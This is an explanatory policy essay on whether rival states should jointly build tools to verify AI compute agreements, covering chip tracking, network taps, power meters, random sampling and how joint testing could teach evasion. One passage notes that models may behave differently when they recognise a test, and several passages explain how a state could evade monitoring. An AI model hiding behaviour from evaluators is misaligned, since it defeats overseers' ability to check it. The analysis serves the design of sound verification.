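# Should Rival States Jointly Develop the Tools for Verifying AI Agreements?

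## What verification involves and what joint development could mean

Verifying an AI agreement means checking whether each party's claims about its AI activities are true, so that the others can tell whether it is complying. The practice comes from arms control. American and Soviet inspectors checked each other's arsenals under bilateral treaties, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, a third party, checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. Work on verification for AI has barely started. Researchers have proposed security features inside chips, monitoring devices for data centres, common rules for counting computation and cryptographic proofs about how a company trained a model, mostly with the United States and China in mind. Most of these tools need more development before governments can install them with any confidence, and it is an open question whether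 the two rivals should do any of that development together.

### Checking a ceiling on training

An agreement might prohibit any party from carrying out a training run above an agreed amount of compute. Training creates or changes a model by adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, using vast quantities of data. Inference is running a finished model, for example to answer a question or write a program. "Compute" refers to both the chips and the arithmetic operations they perform, and the limit in this rule would be a number of operations.

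Proposals differ widely on how much computation a training run may use. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from superintelligent AI, drafted an agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals. Four of them specify a ceiling, which is 10²⁴ operations in the institute's draft, 10²⁵ in another, and 10²⁷ in the other two. The Nvidia H100, a chip used in this literature as a unit of size, performs very roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in a well-run training job. Ten thousand of them would reach 10²⁴ operations in three days and 10²⁵ in a month, but would need about eight years to reach 10²⁷.

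*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, uses two terms from computer security. The prover is the party whose compliance is in question, and the verifier is the party that checks it. A prover may be a company, or a government answering for the companies on its territory. A verifier may be another government or a third party. Between the United States and China, each state would be both prover and verifier, so each would want tools that are hard to fool and hard to spy with. In ordinary computer security you can usually trust somebody, such as the chip's maker or the cloud operator, but here the verifier has to allow for the possibility that the designers, manufacturers, cloud operators and users are all working together on a government's orders.

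A verifier of the training rule would start by locating the chips. New chips are easier to track than existing ones because so few firms can make them. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory used with them, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors at a small number of plants could track each new chip to the data centre where it is used.

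Chips already sold are harder to track. Of about 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to the company that owns them, but its catalogue of large sites accounts for only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that about a million would remain unaccounted for after a more thorough search. Satellites can identify a data centre above roughly 10 megawatts, the draw of 10,000 H100s, by its cooling plant. In the single test behind that figure, an image classifier found every site above that size and missed every smaller one in its sample, which was only four. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container that looks ordinary from outside. On the arithmetic above, they would perform 10²⁴ operations in under ten months, so someone could break a ceiling that low at a site satellites are unlikely to spot. Breaking a ceiling of 10²⁷ within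 a year would take some 80,000 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out a hidden site of that size, though they think 100,000 chips would be difficult to conceal.

The verifier also has to check what the known chips ran. In Baker and colleagues' scheme, the prover declares its large clusters and the work it did on them, and the verifier tests the declaration. Suppose the ceiling is 10²⁵ operations. The prover might report a run of 9 × 10²⁴ operations that really took three times as many, or it might report the larger run truthfully and hope the verifier doesn't add up the figures. A rule that covers only training saves the verifier some work, because it can ignore the details of what a block of chips did once it knows they did only inference. But the rule also gives the prover a motive to disguise training as inference. A cap on how many chips a state may own would be even simpler to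 check, because the verifier would not have to examine how the chips were used.

A declaration can also be accurate but incomplete. A data centre might run a second job without reporting it, so the verifier has to establish that the declared jobs account for nearly everything the chips did. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes one method, in which the verifier keeps a timestamped digital fingerprint of all traffic entering and leaving the data centre, and the prover must later show that its declared jobs match that traffic.

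A party that intends to cheat will look for the check least likely to catch it. Baker and colleagues conclude that a verification regime is about as strong as its weakest part. If a verifier has a 95% chance of spotting a false declaration and a 20% chance of finding a hidden site, it has a 20% chance of catching a competent cheater, who will choose the hidden site.

All of this concerns chips and operations, mostly for practical reasons, although governments worry about what the models can do. Algorithms and datasets take up little space, and anyone who has them can copy them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a short brief by independent scientists, says large-scale compute is different because it is detectable, excludable (one can physically withhold chips from somebody), quantifiable, and concentrated in a few hands. High-end AI chips are also specialised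 as well as bulky, and Baker and colleagues contrast them with electricity, which also needs a lot of visible equipment but has so many other uses that a verifier auditing it would have to pry into a great deal of business unconnected with AI.

Compute is still only a proxy for capability, and it becomes less reliable over time. As algorithms improve and chips multiply, smaller operators can reach a given capability. Baker and colleagues doubt that anyone could maintain a fixed limit indefinitely. They see verification as a way to monitor the newest systems while the rest of the world prepares its defences.

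### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues sort the available methods into six layers. Each layer, if fully built, should be able to establish compliance on its own, so a state that distrusts one can rely on another.

1. Security features inside the AI chips keep and sign a record of what the chips ran.
2. Network taps, devices outside the chips, copy some of the data passing between machines, and the verifier looks for discrepancies with the declared work.
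3. Analog sensors such as power meters show how hard the chips worked, while separate trusted chips rerun samples of the declared work to see whether it gives the declared results.
4. Whistleblower programmes give employees a protected, and perhaps paid, way to report a violation.
5. Interviews put the verifier's questions to staff, who would have to keep a false story consistent.
6. National intelligence agencies collect evidence by their own means, with or without the prover's cooperation.

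The chip features, taps and sensors are engineering problems, so rival states could research them jointly. Interviews, whistleblower schemes and espionage depend on people. Two governments could negotiate the terms of the first two, but there is little to invent, and neither will develop its espionage with the other's help.

States could use the human layers soon, but it is unclear how well they would work, and automation may weaken them. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, any of whom might talk, but they note that fewer people could be involved as AI takes over more of the research. Automation would not weaken the technical layers in this way, but they are unfinished. In mid-2025 the same researchers judged that a determined prover could probably get around all three technical layers until substantial further work was done,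 and that most of the specific problems were receiving little or no attention.

Some of that work is under way on a small scale. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the hardware engineering firm Amodo describes its pilot on a single rack of Nvidia chips. It also describes a testbed run by the startup Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team attacks verification mechanisms and publishes what it finds, including failures. On power metering, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) sets out a series of checks a verifier could use to limit hidden work, but notes that no verifier can yet carry out one of the steps. The UN Scientific Advisory Board gathered expert estimates for hardware-based verification between states, which ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility.

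### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies raised the matter with the US government in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed it as companies.

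The signatories asked Washington to back an "international effort" to create the technical and institutional means of controlling how fast automated AI research advances. They did not ask for a slowdown itself. They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that competitive pressure keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone, and that the world has no means of slowing down together. According to a rough first-day tally relayed by the blog thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, with staff numbers taken from LinkedIn, nearly 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, along with a little over 3% of OpenAI's and about 2% of Google DeepMind's. The signatories were a small minority of staff, but they were unusually senior.

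The economist Christian Catalini replied, in a comment quoted by The Next Web, "If the US labs pace themselves, why would China wait?" An agreement whose terms American inspectors could check might settle that concern, though a promise from Beijing alone would not. Chinese officials would presumably want the same assurance about American companies. Yet the letter never names China, and it leaves open whether the international effort would include rivals or only allies. Dean Ball of OpenAI, who signed the letter, commented that the United States and China would be enough to begin with.

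### Five degrees of joint work

An "international effort" that included China could mean anything from reading each other's papers to sharing a production line. This section distinguishes five degrees of cooperation, using a network tap as the example.

| Degree | What the two sides do | With a network tap |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanging published results | Each side publishes research and reads the other's | Engineers in both countries write papers on tap designs and cite each other |
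| Parallel development | They work separately on the same problem and compare results | Each builds its own tap, runs it against similar test violations, and reports how many it caught |
| Agreeing a specification | They settle in writing what a tool must do, and each builds its own version | The document fixes which traffic the tap records, in what format, and what answer it may display |
| Testing together | Teams from both sides examine the same tool and try to defeat it | American and Chinese engineers attack one device in one laboratory and see every result |
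| Building together | They share the design and oversee the manufacture of a common tool | Both hold the design files, watch the assembly, and may take finished units apart |

Strictly, only joint testing and joint building count as joint development, because in both cases the two sides work on the same tool. An agreed specification is a borderline case, since the two governments share some of the design work but build separately. These forms of cooperation also differ in what each side learns from the other. Published papers contain nothing their authors wanted to keep secret, but a team that helps attack a device learns where it fails, and a team that helps build one may also gain manufacturing knowledge.

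Advocates take positions at several points on this scale. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, proposes what amounts to parallel development for AI safety as a whole. Each country would reduce risks for its own reasons and share limited information about emerging threats and testing methods, and any binding agreement would be a bonus. Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks mutually binding agreements with effective enforcement are probably out of reach for now. A government that shares this view expects no treaty soon that a tap designed with its rival could help verify. A government that thinks it may want a treaty within a few years has more reason to start early, because the UN Scientific Advisory Board expects the more sophisticated on-chip methods to take a few years to develop and deploy on enough of the world's chips.

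Nearer the other end, Baker and colleagues suggest that monitoring devices should be identical for all parties, as simple as possible, open to vetting by everyone and "perhaps jointly developed". The UN Scientific Advisory Board mentions neutral data centres that the parties would build and guard together. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group of American, Chinese and other researchers, discuss "mutually trusted R&D" directly. They say that arrangements acceptable to both countries will need more research and testing, and the involvement of public authorities and industry.

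The degree of collaboration can also vary within a project. Two governments might build the hardware of a network tap together, agree on a specification for the records it keeps, and each write their own software to analyse those records, so that neither has to rely on the other's code to look for cheating.

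## The argument that joint development creates trust

The argument for building verification tools with a rival has four premises.

1. Rivals will not accept limits on AI that they cannot check.
2. A government will rely on a checking tool only if it has reason to trust it.
3. Taking part in the design and testing of a tool supplies that reason.
4. The work gives away little of military or commercial value.

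The need to verify compliance has good support, at least for limits that are burdensome to keep. Only the claim that taking part in development creates trust favours joint work over separate work, and that claim has the least evidence. Its supporters mostly assert it or point to the Cold War.

### Which limits need checking

If a state limits its AI training and its rival does not, the state falls behind and is still exposed to whatever the rival builds. Wagman (2026), a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, concludes in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational only if a state is confident enough that its rival is constrained too. Wagman thinks a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes could provide that confidence without trust. Scher and colleagues assume the parties to their draft agreement would not trust each other, so they made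 verification a key part of it.

Rivals sometimes make agreements without any checks. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans would keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and they announced no means of verifying it. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) cite this as an example of cooperation between rivals in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* Another of their examples is that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. Neither case involved much sacrifice, because a government has its own reasons to keep software away from the launch decision, and Americans were safer if Soviet weapons could not go off by accident.

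So the premise holds for limits that a cheater would gain by breaking. A ceiling on training is one example, since a state that breaks it may get a stronger model while the other side holds back. A promise to test models for dangerous capabilities is a less clear example, because a careful government might test them whatever its rival did.

### Whether trust has to come first

Two governments that distrust each other too much to accept unchecked promises may also distrust each other too much to build the tools for checking them together. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong (2026), an associate professor at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy in Beijing, argues that the usual advice to rebuild trust before cooperating has the order wrong. Dong points out that Cold War rivals did not wait until they trusted each other to pursue arms control. They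 used seismic monitoring, satellite imagery and on-site inspections so that neither side had to depend on the other's good intentions.

Dong wants Chinese and American scientists, with colleagues in Europe, Singapore and elsewhere, to start building tools for verifying AI agreements now. Some would be tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did. Others would use cryptography to show an outsider that something happened without revealing anything about the model's weights or data. Dong writes that verification "must be continuous, independent and jointly designed".

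Most of Dong's essay is about testing how models behave, which is harder than establishing how much computation a data centre performed. Dong concedes that models are opaque, change quickly and may act differently when they recognise a test, and that the choice of red lines and test data will stay political. Metering a data centre's power use avoids the problem of models recognising tests, although the people running the data centre may still cheat. In that respect, Dong's argument is easier to apply to compute limits than to the model tests it was written for.

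Three weeks later Dong's colleague Xiao, the deputy director of the same centre, published *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), which discussed how to keep terrorists and criminals from misusing AI. Xiao judged the main obstacles to be "less technical than political" and thought progress in official talks would probably need a minimum of mutual confidence. *The Closing Window* (2026) similarly argues that the major powers need enough trust to agree to a mutual verification regime in the first place. It suggests that they begin by exchanging information, such as the locations of their large data centres and their internal AI capabilities.

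Dong and Xiao mean different things by trust, so their views are largely compatible. Dong means the belief that the other side will keep its word, and a good verification tool reduces the need for that belief. Xiao means the conditions that allow people to work together at all. Xiao asks both governments to avoid new sanctions just before a meeting, and wants scientists to be able to take part without fearing that it will affect their future travel. A joint project would need this second kind of trust from the start.

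*Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the US and Chinese governments agreed to keep talking about AI safety and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. An alert system requires much less cooperation than a shared laboratory, but officials could use the talks to raise the idea of one. The think tank IFP recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

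### Why neither side would accept the other's tools

The United States and China already treat each other's ordinary commercial technology as a possible security threat. Xiao lists American restrictions on imports of advanced Chinese humanoid robots and internet-connected power inverters. China's national vulnerability database reported what it described as a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba then banned its staff from using the model. If Alibaba won't let its programmers use Claude, a Chinese AI company seems unlikely to let an American device record the traffic in its main data centre.

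Dong also complains that American institutions write the standards for judging frontier models, and write them for products that American firms build. Dong argues that terms such as "frontier threshold" have become tools of industrial policy, used to protect some firms and make export controls seem legitimate. Whether or not this is fair, a Chinese official who believes it will also distrust a measuring instrument that Americans designed alone.

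The same suspicion is a reason not to start with American export controls. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) points out that the United States could try out verification mechanisms on its own export controls and later use them to monitor international agreements. One mechanism estimates a chip's location from how long the chip takes to answer a signal from trusted servers. The United States could begin without Chinese help and would soon learn what works in practice. But the tools would first have been used to enforce American restrictions on China, which would give Beijing a reason to distrust them.

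Some verification tools work only if both sides trust them. American officials must believe that a network tap in a Chinese data centre would reveal undeclared work, and Chinese officials must believe that it sends nothing else abroad. By contrast, only the country that owns a satellite has to believe its pictures. Bucknall and colleagues expect that a trusted agreement will depend on the parties being able to verify both a shared tool and all the hardware, software and procedures on which it relies. They want cooperation to start as far down these layers as possible.

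### What taking part would add

Suppose American and Chinese engineers design a network tap together. The Chinese engineers would know why each component is there, and could object to any that nobody could explain. The American engineers would have tried to sneak traffic past the tap themselves, so they would not have to rely on a Chinese report that such attempts had failed. Each team could then tell its government what it had seen.

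Bucknall and colleagues expect this kind of cooperation to increase trust in the resulting tools, which would make states more likely to use them. They add that the tools would be more likely to work with each country's existing equipment. They do not test either claim, because they set out to study the risks of cooperation and left the specific benefits to others. As historical support, they cite the American and Soviet Joint Verification Experiment, which they credit with helping to advance arms control agreements.

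Chinese and Western scientists endorsed the idea in September 2024 at the third meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), in Venice. According to the organisers' announcement, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, the participants included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and Geoffrey Hinton, and the Tsinghua professor Xue Lan. In their *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), they asked states to cooperate on AI safety separately from their wider competition. They thought global trust would need "international collaborations developing and stress-testing verification methods".

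The Venice group proposed to pay for this through a set of Global AI Safety and Verification Funds. In one published copy of the statement, the funds would grow to "a significant fraction" of the world's spending on AI research and development. *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels's article in the magazine *Noema*, reproduces a version that sets the target at a third. The first verification methods would let a state check an AI developer's test results. Later ones might let it check another state's claims, including declarations of large training runs.

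The scientists in Venice wanted the research to be trusted because it was independent. They thought it would be independent if many governments and philanthropists funded it and people all over the world carried it out. Washington and Beijing would then trust the results because neither was in charge, whereas in a project they ran together, each would trust the results because its own people took part. Anyone proposing joint work has to choose between these two sources of trust, or at least decide which parts of the work need which.

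In a November 2026 paper, Shih and colleagues discuss how to turn a broad goal for governing AI into a concrete claim that somebody can check. They group the means of checking into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, which they regard as complementary. They also make a milder version of the first premise, that verification could expand the scope for cooperation between the two countries. This leaves room for some cooperation without verification. The paper is meant to support dialogue and mutual learning before more capable systems call for something more ambitious. It offers considerations for research that both countries would trust, but no finished plan.

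The people and organisations behind these endorsements overlap. The Safe AI Forum, a nonprofit, organises the dialogues and published the paper by Shih and colleagues. Saad Siddiqui of the Forum was a lead author of the study of rival cooperation and also worked on the 2026 paper. Bengio attended the Venice meeting and contributed to the study. Their agreement shows that a well-connected group of scientists finds joint verification research sensible, but it is much weaker evidence of what security officials in either capital would accept.

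Trust does not automatically pass from the people who do joint work to the people who use it. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a prize essay by Yaqi Li, describes a joint product that has already run into this problem. Since 2019, the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University have held twelve rounds of Track II talks on AI, in which the participants are experts who don't speak for their governments. In August 2024 they published a shared glossary of AI terms, with American and Chinese definitions side by side. Li considers it more precise than any terminology the American government has produced, but finds no mechanism for getting its definitions into the work of the US standards agency.

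Li describes a different difficulty in China. Research institutes there are closer to the state, which gives them more influence on policy but leaves Western colleagues wondering whether a Chinese co-author is speaking independently. That is a serious worry for a glossary or a scientific assessment, but closeness to the state might help with a network tap. Chinese officials who will have to live with the device need to hear from people they trust that it is safe, and those people may well work in a state laboratory. The same goes for American officials. If only academics take part in joint development, they will have a reason to trust the tool, but the two governments will probably want to examine it again themselves.

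### Other ways to earn trust

One alternative to joint development is to let the other side inspect the finished product. Under the Open Skies Treaty, member states fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory. Bucknall and colleagues explain that the host country may examine the aircraft before the flight, to confirm that it carries only the agreed sensors at the agreed resolution, or may supply its own aircraft. This gives the host a reason to trust the equipment without having helped design it. A network tap is harder to inspect, because technicians can measure a camera's resolution but would find it much harder to rule out a hidden function in a modern chip. If the host supplies the tap instead, the verifier has a new reason to doubt it.

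Publishing everything would let engineers in every country, including China and the United States, inspect the tool without an invitation. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing it as open-source software and paying large rewards to anyone who finds a weakness, as a defence against a partner who plants a backdoor. Publication might be nearly enough for software, or for a rule on how to count operations. It is not enough for a physical device, because a published design does not prove that the factory followed it. Publication also gives the other side no say in what the tool should measure, which was largely what Dong complained about in American standards.

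Independent replication goes further, because it lets a sceptic repeat a test instead of reading about it. Dong favours replicable tests run by third parties. How well replication works depends on what is being measured. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives the example of the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces, whose inspectors used detectors that distinguished missile types by their neutron emissions. Trained experts could independently validate these physical measurements against objective standards, but nothing comparable exists for detecting a harmful AI system before it does harm. This is a problem for any agreement about what models may do. A compute limit is closer to the nuclear case, because electrical power and network traffic are physical quantities, and two laboratories with the same equipment and chips should get the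 same readings.

Parallel development gives each government a tool that its own engineers built, which is about as good a reason for trust as a government can have. That would be enough for a satellite, which the other state does not have to host. But American officials' trust in an American tap would not reassure the Chinese data centre that had to host it. Comparing results helps somewhat, because two independent designs that catch the same test violations are less likely to share a flaw. But the comparison does not show the host what else the foreign device might be recording.

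Sheehan's case for working in parallel does not depend on any of this, because it is not about verification tools. Sheehan thinks the most important decisions will be domestic, and that talks between the countries can make both sides' systems safer and let each side know what precautions the other takes. An American official cannot simply believe a Chinese counterpart who claims to take some risk very seriously, but a long conversation often makes it obvious whether the other side has thought hard about the risk. Sheehan describes this as confidence in the other side's understanding rather than its intentions.

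As long as neither country is under any limit, that sort of confidence may be the most useful, but it does not establish whether a particular data centre broke a limit of 10²⁵ operations last month. Sheehan admits that the parallel approach might not be enough, and that the two countries would then "need to adapt quickly". They could not do so if the tools still needed several years of engineering.

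Joint projects are often slow too. Bucknall and colleagues note that ITER, the fusion reactor that rival powers are building together to share its cost, is nine years behind schedule. A tap is far smaller than a fusion reactor, but both governments would still have to approve every design decision. There is a reasonable case for building prototypes separately and then attacking them together, since the attack stage is when first-hand experience adds most to what a published report could provide.

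### How much the work gives away

Bucknall and colleagues address the last premise most directly. The 22 authors, none of whom lists a Chinese affiliation, compared four areas of AI safety research in which rivals might cooperate: verification, shared protocols, infrastructure and the evaluation of models. They asked to what extent work in each area would carry four risks. Their definition of cooperation covers both shared projects and separate work towards a common goal, so their conclusions are not specifically about joint development. They also use "verification" broadly, to include watermarks on AI-generated pictures.

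The first risk is that the research makes AI more capable everywhere. They think this is unlikely for most verification work, which confirms claims about a system without improving it. For example, a method for attesting how much compute went into a training run probably does not affect what the best models can do. The exception is formal verification, which uses mathematical methods to establish that a system has some property. Researchers doing this might discover properties that the system's developers did not know about.

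A discovery like that could also help one side more than the other, so the second risk is that cooperation advances the rival's capabilities in particular. Bucknall and colleagues think the parties can often avoid this by restricting the checks to information they all already have. They compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, which fixes the resolution of sensors to settle in advance how much an observer can see.

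Exposure of sensitive information is a bigger concern. Engineers may need deep knowledge of existing hardware to design a verification mechanism for the inside of a chip, and governments may not want to share that knowledge with a rival. Inspectors checking how much compute a data centre contains might also see what kind of security it has. Some proposed mechanisms would reduce the problem because they do not depend on the specifications of the chip they monitor.

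The fourth risk is that a hostile partner could use the cooperation to do harm. The paper's main concern here is "verification backdoors", which would let the partner who planted them feign compliance later. Backdoors would be much easier to hide in some mechanisms than in others. As a remedy, the paper proposes the open development and bug rewards described above.

With these exceptions, they rank verification and shared protocols as less challenging areas for cooperation than infrastructure and evaluations. Protocols consist mostly of common knowledge. Infrastructure has many uses, so a rival could use shared computers to build something dangerous. Evaluations are harder because testers try to get the best possible performance out of a model, and their techniques can be valuable in themselves. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" improved its results on many tasks, and some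 developers now include the instruction in their products. The authors add that their ranking is no reason to avoid cooperating on the two harder areas.

The comparison suggests that looser cooperation is not always safer. Sheehan says that among the most valuable things the two countries could exchange are their approaches to testing for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to discover new pathogens. Such testing is a form of evaluation, one of the two areas that Bucknall and colleagues consider harder. Sheehan acknowledges that testing for a capability can come close to building it, but would still share a technique that made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable. An American and a Chinese engineer who wrote rules together for counting operations might well reveal less than two governments that worked separately and then shared their methods of testing for pathogen discovery.

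On the evidence so far, the last premise is fairly safe for counting rules but much weaker for features inside advanced chips, where the engineers would need to discuss the hardware itself. The premise is also incomplete, because a partner could learn where the tool fails during testing and later use that knowledge to evade it. Bucknall and colleagues consider a partner who plants a weakness in the tool, but they do not discuss this risk. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that research on verification could help evaders, and a partner in joint testing would see the results before outsiders did.

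## The objection that shared knowledge teaches evasion

An engineer who spends a year trying to get past a network tap learns where it fails, and if that engineer works for a rival government, the rival learns it too. Critics of joint development can mean several different things by this objection, and the remedies differ.

The partner might learn a tool's weak points and later use them to cheat. Nobody has to plan this in advance. An engineer could take part in good faith in 2027 and then receive orders in 2030 to help hide a training run.

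The partner might instead plant a backdoor during joint development so that the finished tool misses the partner's violations. This requires bad intent from the beginning, and the backdoor stays in the tool, where the other side might find it.

Finally, the partner could apply what it learns to systems outside the agreement. Someone who has learned to defeat the security features of a commercial AI chip can use that skill against any company or ministry that relies on such chips. This harm could occur even if the two governments never signed an agreement. In the study that set out four risks of cooperation, Bucknall and colleagues warn that inspectors in data centres could gather details of the installed hardware and its vulnerabilities.

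How much joint work adds to these dangers depends on what the rival would learn anyway. Chinese engineers would presumably insist on taking an American tap apart before allowing it into a Chinese data centre, so they would learn its design even if the United States had developed it alone. Joint development would give them that knowledge earlier, along with a record of which attacks had worked. Spy satellites are different because the state they photograph never gets to examine them.

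### Why a cheater may know the design

Cryptographers usually assume that the enemy has a copy of the system. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers, one of which was that the enemy should be able to steal the system without causing trouble. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, gives the modern version, which is that a cryptosystem's security must lie only in the choice of its keys, and its designers should assume everything else is public.

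Kerckhoffs also wanted keys that were easy to change. Petitcolas combines the two rules, advising that any security system have as few secrets as possible and that those secrets be easy to replace. If someone steals a key, its owner can issue a new one. But if a system depends on keeping its whole design secret and someone steals the design, the owner has to redesign the system and replace every machine.

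Random checks let a verifier follow this advice. Suppose a data centre divides the record of its work into short segments, and the verifier checks 1% of them, chosen at random. A violation spans 300 segments, and checking any one of those would expose it. Each has a 99% chance of escaping the check, so the chance that the verifier catches the violation is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

The chance of detection is still 95% even if the cheater knows the sampling rate, the method of checking and this formula. But the random choice of segments must stay secret, like a cryptographic key, because a cheater who can predict it can keep the violation out of those segments, and the chance of detection then falls to zero.

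Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute works out similar figures in *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a draft that the institute hosts under the title *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*. If 1% of the work breaks the rules, 300 random checks have a 95.1% chance of finding at least one violation, and 100 checks have a 63.4% chance. If only 0.1% of the work breaks the rules, the verifier needs about 3,000 checks to reach 95%. These figures barely depend on the size of the data centre, but they assume that each check detects any violation in the work it examines.

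A partner that knows the weak points can undermine that last assumption. If joint testing taught the cheater how to get half of its violating segments through a check, the chance of detection in the example would fall from 95% to about 78%. The verifier could restore it by checking 2% of segments instead of 1%. If the cheater could get nine in ten through, detection would fall to 26%, and the verifier would have to check 10% of segments. A trick that always works would defeat any amount of checking. The first two cases assume that each check succeeds or fails independently, which favors the verifier, since a trick that works on one segment will often work on the rest.

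The verifier can stop a cheater from predicting the sample by choosing it after the work is finished. In Cankaya's design, the prover stores the data centre's traffic, and the verifier already holds fingerprints of that traffic when it names the pieces it wants to examine. The prover can't then alter those pieces without being caught, because an altered version would no longer match its fingerprint.

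Both sides also need to believe the choice was random, because a prover might otherwise suspect the verifier of picking the segments with the most valuable secrets. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* describes a design that uses coin-flip protocols to generate random numbers and has no processor that both sides must trust. In a textbook coin-flip protocol, each side picks a number and gives the other a cryptographic commitment, which hides the number but prevents any later change. Then both reveal their numbers and combine them. The result is unpredictable as long as at least one side chose at random. Either side could still refuse to reveal its number, so the rules would have to treat a refusal as a failed check.

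### When detection depends on a hidden limit

In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), the legal scholar Peter Swire points out that nobody expects a military base to reveal where its booby traps are, but software developers often have to reveal a lot about their code before others will trust it. In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), he considers how much a disclosure would help attackers and how much it would improve the defence. Secrecy works best against a first attack, and much less well if attackers can easily probe the defences many times and learn from each attempt, as they can with firewalls, encryption and mass-market software.

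Swire's model also includes how much an attacker learns from each attempt. According to the Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), Swire concludes that secrecy helps a great deal in surveillance. People under surveillance often don't find out what the watcher noticed, so a failed attempt to hide teaches them little.

On this reasoning, Kerckhoffs's principle applies to a tap in the prover's own building. Cankaya concedes that a state could secretly rehearse attacks on a replica and use only those that proved reliable. Keeping the design secret would not prevent this for long. The principle applies much less to a satellite, because its target can't buy a copy and may never learn what its pictures revealed.

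A power meter is somewhere in between. Suppose a site has 10,000 Nvidia H100s, and its meter cannot reveal undeclared work on fewer than 200 of them. At the speed assumed earlier, 200 chips perform 10²⁴ operations in about five months. A cheater that knows only that the limit is between 50 and 200 chips has to stay below 50 to be safe, and would need about 19 months. Hiding the limit therefore slows a cautious cheater by a factor of four. Two teams that calibrated the meter together would both know the limit, and this advantage would disappear.

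The secrecy of the meter's limit might not have lasted anyway, because the host could calibrate an identical meter in its own laboratory. A better solution is to make sure that any computing the meter misses is too small to matter. If the ceiling were 10²⁷ operations, 200 chips would take about 400 years to reach it, and the two governments could publish the meter's limit without much concern, unless a cheater could coordinate hundreds of such sites. If the ceiling were 10²⁴, the governments would need a more sensitive meter or another check that didn't depend on power.

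Security specialists disagree about how much security should rely on secrecy. *Physical Security Maxims* (Johnston, 2008) applies Kerckhoffs's principle to physical security and warns against relying on long-term secrets, partly because people and organisations can't keep them. Johnston, who worked on vulnerability assessment at Argonne National Laboratory, calls the maxims tongue-in-cheek but "essentially correct 80-90% of the time". An article from CERIAS, Purdue University's information security centre, argues instead that a vulnerability nobody has discovered does no harm yet, and that hiding details makes an attacker work harder, which is why military systems do it.

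Keeping a detail of a verification tool secret may delay evasion for a while, but an agreement meant to last a decade can't depend on that secrecy.

### What to share and what to keep

Two governments that accepted this reasoning could share most of a tool and still keep secret the details that make cheating risky. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) includes a similar division among its best practices, under the heading "Transparent infrastructure; secret test content". For a limit on compute, the division might work as follows.

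| Item | Share or keep | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The claim to check, such as "this cluster ran only inference" | Share | The prover has to know what it must show |
| Device designs and source code | Share | The host will want to examine them anyway, and outsiders can look for backdoors |
| The sampling rate | Share | Random checks still work when the cheater knows the rate |
| Signing keys | Keep | Anyone who holds a device's key can forge its records |
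| Random draws | Keep until the prover can no longer alter its records | A cheater can avoid a sample it can predict |
| National intelligence sources | Keep | A state that knows the sources can avoid them |
| Flaws found in testing | Hard case | Disclosure helps engineers fix a flaw, but it also helps a cheater until they do |

If the agreement also covered what models can do, the test questions would need to be kept secret too, because a developer who knew them could train a model to pass.

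If the teams find a flaw before anyone has installed the device, they can easily fix it, and neither side gains much from having known about it. A flaw is much more awkward to deal with when thousands of devices are already in use, particularly if the only remedy is to replace a part at every site. Johnston, in *A Model for How to Disclose Physical Security Vulnerabilities*, points out that disclosure can help the wrong people, but that defenders are unlikely to fix a flaw they don't know about. He thinks the right amount of disclosure is especially unclear for physical security, and proposes a scoring system to help decide how much to reveal and to whom.

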